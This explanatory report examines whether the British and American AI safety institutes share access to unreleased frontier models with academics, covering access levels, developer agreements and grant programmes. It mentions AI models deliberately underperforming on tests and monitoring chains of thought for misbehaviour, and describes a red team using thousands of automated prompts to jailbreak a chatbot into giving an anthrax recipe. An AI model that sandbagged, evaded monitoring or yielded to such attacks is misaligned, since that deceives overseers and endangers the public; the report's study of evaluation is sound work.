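# Do Government AI Safety Institutes Give Outside Researchers Access to Frontier Models?

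## What are government AI safety institutes, and what could they pass on to researchers?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests powerful AI models and studies the harm they could do. Most of its work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A handful of developers build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best known. Developers let some institutes use new models before the public can, and sometimes supply versions they do not sell. Staff at these institutes can therefore run experiments that almost no university can. It is much less clear how much this access benefits outside researchers, the academics and independent scientists who work for neither a developer nor an institute.

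Two of these bodies matter most, one British and one American. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar ones.

### The UK institute

The British institute began with a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026. In November 2023 he announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI.

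The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no regulatory power, so it gets only what developers agree to provide. The New York Times reported that it had about 100 employees, who came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute claims over 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". Its leaders are close to the centre of government. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister.

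Published figures for its funding measure different things. The New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million, about $480 million. That must cover several years, because Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, gives the annual budget as about £66 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reported that the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million in October 2026, which is nearly two years' spending at the current rate.

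### The US centre

The American institute dates from the same month as the British one. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

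The US centre got its third name in the autumn of 2026. In late September, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar, in *'Yes, we will make that change'*, described the change as linguistic, since the order kept the existing legal definition for the time being. By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Much of the writing about it uses the older initials, so "the US centre" is a safer label than any of the three names.

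NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. It is to be industry's main government contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and coordinates with other federal agencies. The list does not mention universities, whereas the British institute says it works with the "wider research community".

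The centre is also much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would raise that to $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November 2026 Associated Press report on ABC News, put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that July, gave the British institute almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer included half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan, which brought the American total to about $15 million. Its staffing ratio implies an American team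 of roughly thirty, if both headcounts include the same kinds of staff.

The centre's leadership has also been unsettled. The government removed one director within days of his appointment in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently begun informally answering to the White House as well. An academic seeking a research partnership with the centre would be dealing with a team that has little money and an uncertain chain of command.

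### Why the public product falls short

Anyone with a credit card can use most frontier models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's software send prompts and collect answers. That is enough for plenty of good research, but studying dangerous capabilities often requires more access.

Timing is part of the reason, because a researcher who waits for the public release can report a danger only after customers have the model. Some models never reach the public in the form that the institutes saw. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from general release because it feared the model's hacking abilities. The UK institute, the only government body outside the United States with access, released its findings six days after the announcement. At that point an academic who doubted the findings had no access to the model and could not repeat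 the tests.

The public product also has safeguards, which hide the raw capability a tester wants to measure. When a chatbot declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, name this as a main reason why tests on the commercial product are unreliable, along with rate limits, which cap how many queries a customer may send. They propose giving testers access to a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and the ability to turn off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Here, "safeguards-off" means any such version.

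Institutes could also pass on permission to attack a model. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to attack a model's safeguards or seek help with weapons, and a researcher who does so anyway risks losing the account. The UK institute has a red team whose job is to make such attacks. The New York Times watched four of its members ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. After it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same work done from an ordinary university account would look like an attempted crime.

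Replication is a less obvious problem. Developers update and retire their models, so a result may be impossible to check a few months later. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep stable access to a fixed version of a model even after a newer one is released.

An academic without special access can still download an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers the developer has published, and do almost anything with it. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. On that measure, a university laboratory using open models is perhaps half a year behind. This may hardly matter for research on how models work in general, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to check a claim about a particular new model or study the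 safeguards a particular company has built around it.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Access also differs in how far into the model a tester can see. Charnock and colleagues sort it into three kinds.

Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. The term covers both a pre-release model with its safeguards off and a public chatbot, though access to the first is far more informative. Testers cannot try every possible prompt, so black-box testing may miss a dangerous behaviour triggered by one they did not think of.

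Grey-box access adds some internal information or control. The tester may fine-tune the model (train it further on data the tester chooses) or see its log-probabilities, the scores from which the model picks each next word or word fragment. Log-probabilities can make estimates much more precise. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. Estimating that rate by sampling takes about 2,500 queries for a standard error of 0.2 percentage points (the error is √(p(1−p)/n), with p = 0.01). With log-probabilities, a tester can read the rate off a single query, at least when the answer is short and doesn't follow a long chain of reasoning. The same scores can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, which is one reason developers are reluctant to show them.

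White-box access gives testers full access to a model's internals. They can read and alter its activations, the signals that pass between its layers, and use its gradients, which show how a small change in the model's internal numbers would change its output. With these tools, they can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, which its answers alone may not reveal. A developer can offer the tools through an API and keep the model on its own servers, so it doesn't have to hand over a copy.

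Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds with two other things that a tester needs, information and time, to make three access levels.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the tester learns about it | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box use, including helpful-only versions and the option to switch filters off | Minimal: for example, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the topics left out of its training data | At least 20 business days |
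| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Substantial: for example, a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Comprehensive: for example, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

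The levels are an interpretation of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code doesn't define precisely. The levels describe what should happen more than what does. Even AL1, the lowest, requires four working weeks, yet the UK institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 to be "clearly within reach" for developers today. They knew of no external evaluator that had tried AL3's white-box access on a closed model. They worked from public documents, so private arrangements may allow more access than they could see.

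In this scheme a government institute is itself an external evaluator that needs a developer to grant it access. An academic who hopes to get access through an institute depends on both the developer and the institute, and is unlikely to get deeper access than the institute has.

### Five things an institute could pass on

The most direct thing an institute could share is access to the model itself. If the UK institute had been able to give a university's computer security group a login to Mythos in April 2026, the group could have put its own questions to a model the public could not use. This would give researchers more freedom than any other form of sharing, but it would also require the most trust from the developer.

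An institute could instead offer a researcher a place on its team. A lecturer might spend a year's leave with the red team, or keep the university post and join a single study as a co-author. The researcher would then work with the model at the institute, so the model would not have to be moved. This arrangement reduces the researcher's independence. Someone on the institute's payroll is no longer an outside researcher, and even a co-author may need the institute's consent to publish.

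Money or computing is easier to give away because it doesn't expose a developer's secrets. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK institute for research on making AI systems behave as intended, has over £27 million for about 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that. Such a grant can pay for salaries, processors or API credits (prepaid use of a model, usually the publicly available version), but it can't buy the use of an unreleased model unless access comes with the grant.

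Some researchers wouldn't need direct access to the model if the institute ran a test for them. A linguist who suspects that safeguards fail in Welsh could send in 500 prompts and get back a table of scores. NIST has announced something similar, a closed-off testbed where researchers can have evaluations done, although a NIST division other than the US centre runs it. This arrangement works well for questions that researchers can specify in advance but poorly for exploratory work, where they choose each prompt based on the previous answer.

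The last thing an institute can pass on is derived findings, meaning the results, data and tools that it produces with its access and then releases. Examples include the comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks and the UK institute's study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. Anyone can read these findings, so they reach far more people than direct access to a model could. But the institute chooses what to study and publish, and the New York Times reported that the UK institute keeps much of its research for certain government agencies and companies.

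The following sections cover these five in turn, starting with what developers let the two institutes use, because an institute cannot share a model it does not have.

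## What access do the British and American institutes have, and on what terms?

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. Both depend on access agreements, which are voluntary contracts or memoranda under which a developer lets an institute test its models. Very little of their wording is public. Official announcements give a fair amount of detail about what the institutes receive, but much less about who may use it.

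### Britain's arrangements with developers

The UK institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, three months after its launch. It has since published results from tests of OpenAI's o1 before its release and of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It calls its work with the two companies "ongoing voluntary collaborations". In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on society's resilience to AI.

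Because the arrangements are voluntary, a developer can withhold a model. Anthropic did so in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, and the UK did not regain access until October.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is easier to examine because the government has published a memorandum. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by DSIT, the institute's parent department, the company is to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange information with it about new capabilities and security risks. The memorandum is not legally binding and lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028. It doesn't define "priority", so it is unclear how early the institute gets a model or whether the safeguards are off. It also allows the two sides to make binding agreements,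 but doesn't disclose whether they have any.

The memorandum gives British scientists outside government priority access to Google DeepMind's tools for scientific work, including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and the weather-forecasting model WeatherNext. The officials who drafted it evidently had university researchers in mind, but included them in the part about scientific discovery and left them out of the part about security. It therefore offers nothing to a computer scientist who wants to test the safeguards on an unreleased Gemini model.

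### The research memorandum with Google DeepMind

In the same week, the institute and Google DeepMind announced a separate memorandum on joint research. According to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the memorandum provides for "shared access to data and ideas", joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. They would start by studying how to monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour and how AI affects economic activity.

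The company's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), goes a little further and includes proprietary models among the things Google DeepMind will share. It also adds a third subject, "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but still behaves in ways that are bad for people's wellbeing. The discrepancy over models probably matters little in practice, since the wider memorandum already promises the institute access to them.

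The two accounts agree that the institute's researchers get to work with the company's researchers and that everyone else gets the publications. Isaac, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2025) that neither side would pay the other and that the work would look at questions "on the horizon" rather than present models. An academic who joined one of these studies might therefore learn a good deal without getting access to the company's newest system. Neither announcement includes the memorandum, so it is unclear from them whether a university could join.

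### The American agreements

The US centre made its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

On 5 May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. CIO Dive identifies the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced the agreements without publishing them, so outsiders can't compare the old terms with the new ones.

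According to the announcement, the centre can evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do other research on them. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where an academic without a security clearance could not take part. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may join the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies. The US centre therefore opens its evaluations to people outside its own staff, but NIST mentions only people who work for the government.

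American developers may be under more pressure to cooperate than the word "voluntary" suggests. In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk even though the company was cooperating with the centre's tests, CIO Dive reported. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that depends on federal goodwill has reasons to cooperate that aren't written in any agreement. But neither action gave the centre a right to demand a model for testing.

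### The June 2026 order and later changes

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created another route to unreleased models, in which the centre has a smaller role. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the Treasury, the defence department and the Department of Homeland Security in charge. They need only consult the Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities.

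Developers may then give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, which barely meets the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues set for their lowest access level, and only if the developer allows the whole period. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

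Two of the order's provisions could conceivably help outside researchers. Officials are to share their cyber assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and they are to help developers choose the trusted partners who get early access. The assessments would be useful to an academic, but they don't provide access to the models. The partners are more likely to be power companies or banks than university laboratories, because the order's stated aim is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

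A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by its August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the framework and had not disclosed the list of trusted partners. The public therefore cannot check whether any university is on the list.

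Since October, the changes have mostly concerned who runs the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre.

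The centre's formal duties look much the same. In late November, NIST still listed voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations among them. The September order behind the centre's latest name doesn't require changes to existing contracts, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, so the new name alone should not have affected the access agreements.

A bill before Congress would go much further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA their covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review each model and could extend the review by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the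 NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline.

The bill is still in committee, and even if it passes, it will give compulsory access to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to the centre. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. He may well be right, but that is not a reason to stop them from testing models as well.

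### From the developer's offer to the published result

Neither institute has published a complete account of any single evaluation, with dates and names. The closest document is UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes the British procedure as of October 2024, though the institute may have changed some of it since. The April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview shows what such a procedure can produce.

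Staff do much of the work before the model arrives. They write down the method, the scoring and the kind of claims they expect to make, then draft the report and get it all approved. The institute calls this preregistration. It helps when a release is only days away and makes it harder to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. External advisers can comment at this stage, so an outside scientist may influence a test without using the model.

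UK AISI says it needs developers to provide a helpful-only version of the model as well as the one customers will get, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the means to fine-tune the model. It also wants to talk regularly with the company's own testers and see their results. Developers don't necessarily meet all of these needs, but they have sometimes given more than ordinary black-box access. eWeek reported that in earlier tests of Anthropic's models, testers worked with early safeguards and data from the company's filters.

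The institute limits access to the model to people who need it. It divides its staff into groups by role and keeps a named list for each. It also gives a code name to each main developer and to each pre-deployment test. A visiting academic would presumably have to be on one of the named lists to use the model.

How long the testing lasts depends partly on what it finds. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they reveal a worrying jump in capability, staff spend another week or two on attacks and prompts designed for that model. The most serious cases need extensive work by subject experts and sometimes trials with human participants, which can take several weeks. The institute described these tiers as an ideal it was working towards. To gain time, it was also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one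 due for release.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but the model had no general release date because Anthropic was giving it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* describes the UK institute's access as "early", but UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives no start date. The institute probably started testing before the announcement, because it published its evaluation so soon afterwards. The evaluation also does not disclose how many people had credentials or whether Anthropic had removed the safeguards.

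The tests are much better documented. Staff first gave the model "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which it must break into a system to find hidden text. They ran the harder ones five times on average, with up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per run. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model had completed any of those tasks before April 2025.

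They then tried it on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The institute estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a human about 20 hours. The model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, or a billion in all. It completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer network, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

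The institute cautioned that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in, but not whether it could break into a well-defended one.

A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a different point in its development, so its access covered more than one version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck with so few attempts (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.37). The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress, since no model had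 completed that simulation before. An outside researcher with access to both checkpoints and enough money could run 50 more attempts on each to test whether the improvement on The Last Ones is real.

The developer normally receives the results first. UK AISI aims to report to the company before deployment, while there is still time to fix weaknesses, but it does not share all of its method. It also seeks guarantees that the developer will not log its prompts, because a company that knew the questions could prepare a model for them. The institute decides what to make public, and for Mythos Preview it released a blog post with success rates and charts.

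American results may reach fewer people. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and Congress began asking why in August. Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, so those agencies may still see the findings.

### May an institute admit anyone else?

No published text gives either institute the right to let an academic use a developer's unreleased model. The British memorandum promises access to the institute alone, and NIST's announcement mentions only evaluators from within government. Neither document expressly forbids outside access, but the detailed terms are secret, so this is only weak evidence that outsiders could be allowed in. NIST lists agreements with private "evaluators" among the centre's duties, but doesn't say whether those evaluators receive models that developers have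 lent to the centre.

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share access to models with each other, and UK AISI records that they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. This is the one apparent precedent for an institute passing its access to another organisation. But by the time of the tests the American institute had its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may not have needed British access. Even if it did, a developer might trust a second government with its model and still refuse a university.

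An institute that wanted to bring in academics would therefore be wise to get the developer's written consent first. It could do this without waiting for a new law. The US centre, for example, has already renegotiated its earlier agreements to suit the Commerce Secretary's priorities, and it could ask for a clause on outside researchers when it next renegotiates.

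## Do British government grants come with access to unreleased models?

None of the published documents for the UK institute's three grant programmes offers access to unreleased models. Grantees get money and advice, and some also get computing resources. If a developer agreed to let academics use an unreleased model, a grant agreement would be an obvious place to put the offer, because the institute already signs these agreements with outside researchers.

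### Systemic Safety Grants

The oldest programme pays for research on how society can cope with AI in areas such as health, education and critical infrastructure. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, distinguishes this from model safety, or making the models themselves less dangerous. The institute chose an initial 20 projects, worth up to £200,000 each. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, gives the planned total as £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase, enough for 20 grants of £200,000.

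The institute meant to use the first results to decide what to fund in a second phase. AISI's *Grants*, a web page from mid-2025, describes the 20 projects as under way but does not mention a second phase.

Besides money, grantees get regular meetings with each other and with the programme's officers. Granted AI also lists "computing resources where needed", which the official guide does not mention. Most of these projects probably don't need an unreleased model. A team studying how a hospital would cope if its AI system failed can learn more from the systems hospitals already use. But because the programme looks two to five years ahead, seeing new models early would still help some grantees decide which risks to study.

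### The Challenge Fund

In March 2025 the institute opened the £5 million Challenge Fund for work closer to its own testing, including research on cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers at universities and non-profits in any country could apply for £50,000 to £200,000. AISI received more than a hundred applications in the first three months. It had planned to pay grantees at the end of their projects, but switched to monthly payments after feedback from applicants, partly to help smaller organisations.

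Of the three programmes, the Challenge Fund is where a model with its safeguards off would be most useful. To find out how much a safeguard achieves, a team has to compare the model's behaviour with and without it, and an ordinary customer can't switch it off. AISI offers Challenge Fund grantees the chance to work with its experts and, "on a case-by-case basis", computing, but it does not offer them models.

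The institute also tells applicants that it could apply their research to "real world model testing". This would mostly benefit the institute. Suppose a university team devises a better test of whether a model can help with hacking. The institute's staff could run the test on an unreleased model, and the team might learn only what the institute chose to publish.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the largest of the three, offers £50,000 to £1 million per project and may consider more. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and about 59% of those shortlisted.

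The fund started in July 2025 with £15 million, and new partners later helped raise it to £27 million. An equal split among 60 projects would be £450,000 each. AISI is inconsistent about whether it has committed all the money. Its announcement describes £27 million as the funding available, while the programme's website, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, describes over £27 million as awarded in the first round.

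Much of the funded research would gain little from an unreleased model. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are using the economics of incentives to study how people might control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a more predictable way to train models, so they need to train their own.

Early access would matter more for AI control, another kind of work the fund supports, which looks for ways to stop a model from doing harm even when it is trying to. A method that works on today's public models may fail on a more capable one, and a grantee without early access will find that out only after the new model is released.

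AISI promised that applications for the next round would open in summer 2026, but apparently they did not. By August the programme's website stated that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. So there is no second-round offer to compare with the first.

### Why credits are not pre-deployment access

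AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists cash, computing credits and help from expert researchers as support that first-round applicants might receive. Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider, was to supply the computing. By August 2026 the programme's website also listed API credits. AISI does not say who supplies these, but the coalition of funders includes several companies that sell access to models.

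Researchers can use cloud computing credits to run open-weight models with white-box access. API credits pay for closed models, which are often more capable, but researchers use those models on the same terms as any other customer.

| | Cloud computing credits | API credits | Pre-deployment access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Open-weight models and the researcher's own | Models on public sale | Models not yet on sale |
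| Safeguards | The researcher can remove them | Normally in place | Sometimes reduced or removed by the developer |
| View of the internals | Full | Little or none | Usually limited |
| When work can start | After the developer publishes the model | After public release | Before public release |

API credits are still worth having, because large experiments are expensive. The UK institute's ten attempts with Mythos Preview on a simulated company network had a combined limit of a billion tokens. Using all of them would cost £10,000 at an illustrative price of £10 per million. A grant could cover that for a model on sale, but not for Mythos Preview, which the public could not buy. Credits also don't by themselves suspend the terms of service that forbid attacks on a model's safeguards.

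In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (August 2025), AISI told applicants that they could request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons, which goes beyond the project's ordinary credits. This would help a team that wanted to keep dangerous outputs off a shared university system, but the team would still have to find its own model to run.

The grant process would also have to change before grants could include early access. First-round applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to announce its decisions between 5 and 19 November. Pre-deployment tests often last only days or weeks, so a researcher who applied to study a particular upcoming model could not expect to receive the grant in time. The grant would have to promise access to any suitable models that arrived during the project.

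Developers would probably want stricter checks on the people involved as well. AISI checks an applicant's legal registration and finances and looks for signs of fraud. It reserves the right to check further, but its published answers do not describe vetting individuals for work with sensitive models.

A grantee may have received more than is promised in these documents. AISI designs each support package separately, and a developer in the coalition could privately offer a grantee early use of a model. The access would then come from the developer, though AISI might have introduced them.

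### What a research sponsor can pass on

Each shortlisted applicant to the Alignment Project works with a research sponsor, whom the institute assigns by subject. For three or four weeks, the sponsor helps improve the proposal, including its method and budget. An independent panel then assesses the application, so that sponsors don't judge proposals they helped write. After the award, the sponsor and grantee typically speak once a month.

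The sponsor is the closest thing to a link with unreleased models in these programmes. A sponsor who has used those models may know something that would save a grantee months of work. Suppose a grantee plans to catch deceptive models by reading their chains of thought, but the sponsor has seen a new model whose chains of thought reveal much less than those of earlier models. The sponsor could suggest a different method without showing anyone the model.

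It is unclear how often this happens. The institute's lists of named people may prevent it, especially if they also restrict who sees unpublished results. A sponsor who isn't on the right list won't know about the new model, and a sponsor who is on it may not be free to explain why the plan is bad.

The sponsor may also have power over the grantee. DSIT's standard grant agreement for the Alignment Project names an AISI research lead as the grant manager, and the department reviews each grant every month. If the sponsor is also the grant manager, the grantee's adviser also monitors the work.

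### What grantees may publish

Applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether funders would have to approve their publications. AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the source of the money and the type of project, and told applicants to clarify any requirements with their funder before releasing results. It also warned of additional considerations for projects with venture capital, which the programme offers to companies in exchange for equity.

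The terms are easier to check for projects that the government itself funds, because DSIT has published its standard agreement. According to AISI's *How to apply*, applicants cannot negotiate it. The agreement does not require grantees to submit their results for approval, and it lets recipients of research grants spend the money on publishing and publicising their findings.

The grantee owns the intellectual property in the material it produces. In return, DSIT gets an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use it in support of other projects, and may reproduce, publish or sell it. This should not stop an academic from writing a paper, but it could matter to one who hopes to start a company, because the government could license the same work to a competitor.

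The confidentiality clause is harder to interpret. A grantee needs written consent to disclose confidential information "belonging to the Authority" (DSIT). The agreement defines confidential information to include anything the parties develop during the funded work, which taken alone would cover the research results. But the grantee owns the material it produces, so the clause probably allows it to publish its own findings. This is less certain for findings made jointly with a research sponsor.

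This clause would also cover any confidential information a sponsor revealed about an unreleased model. The grantee could use the information to plan experiments but would need DSIT's consent to publish it, and DSIT might need the developer's consent. The agreement therefore allows the institute to share such information with a grantee in confidence, if its arrangements with the developer also allow it.

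Two other clauses could make grantees cautious. Either DSIT or the grantee can end a grant without giving a reason, at 30 working days' notice. DSIT can also demand its money back if one of the grantee's employees "brings the Authority into disrepute". The wording does not exclude criticism of the institute, though the drafters presumably had misconduct in mind. The signed agreements may differ from the published copy, which still has a drafter's comment beside the clauses on default asking whether to change or add to the text.

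The earlier Systemic Safety Grants set stricter requirements for openness. Those grantees also own their intellectual property, but they must make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and must release any software under an open-source licence. The only exception is when UK Research and Innovation, the public funder that helps run the programme, agrees otherwise in writing. DSIT's standard terms for the Alignment Project generally leave grantees free to publish but impose neither duty.

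### Developers' money in the fund

OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. The coalition also includes Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic funders.

These contributions could be a sign that developers are willing to support outside researchers, including some whose work could favour approaches that compete with the developers' own. One grantee, the non-profit LawZero, is designing an AI system with a component trained to have as little agency as possible, while several of the coalition's companies sell autonomous agents. Companies that wanted to protect their own approach would be unlikely to choose such a project.

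However, money is much easier to share than a model, so OpenAI's £5.6 million is weak evidence that the company would let academics use its unreleased systems.

The money could also give developers influence over researchers who might otherwise criticise them. AISI lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than DSIT may add their own conditions to a grant. A developer could therefore reject a project that seemed likely to embarrass it, or ask to see the results before publication. The panel that assesses full applications is independent of the research sponsors, but AISI does not state that the panel is independent of the funders.

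These documents contain no evidence that a developer has used its position in this way. The influence could also be subtler, since a researcher who hopes for another grant, or for early access to a model, has a reason to choose subjects that won't annoy the company. This pressure is probably stronger if each company picks its own projects than if the money is pooled. AISI's announcement does not match funders to projects. If the institute published each project's funder and publication terms, outsiders could check whether developer-funded projects avoid awkward subjects.

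## Can academics gain access by working with the British institute's staff?

An academic who wants to use an unreleased model probably has a better chance by joining the institute's staff for a year than by winning one of its grants, but few such posts exist. Academics who stay at their universities can write papers with the institute's staff, but its two large studies of persuasion apparently used only publicly released models. Some outsiders have used unreleased models in a public contest that the institute backed, where the organisers hid which model was which.

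### Two joint studies of persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change people's political views. Five of the ten authors had posts at the UK institute. The other five worked only at universities: Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. *Science* published the study in December 2025.

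The 76,977 participants, all UK adults, rated their agreement with political statements on a 0–100 scale before and after chatting with a model that argued for one side. A control group had no such conversation. When the researchers told a model to use plenty of facts and evidence, it moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as it could. But the most persuasive models were less accurate under the fact-heavy instruction. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

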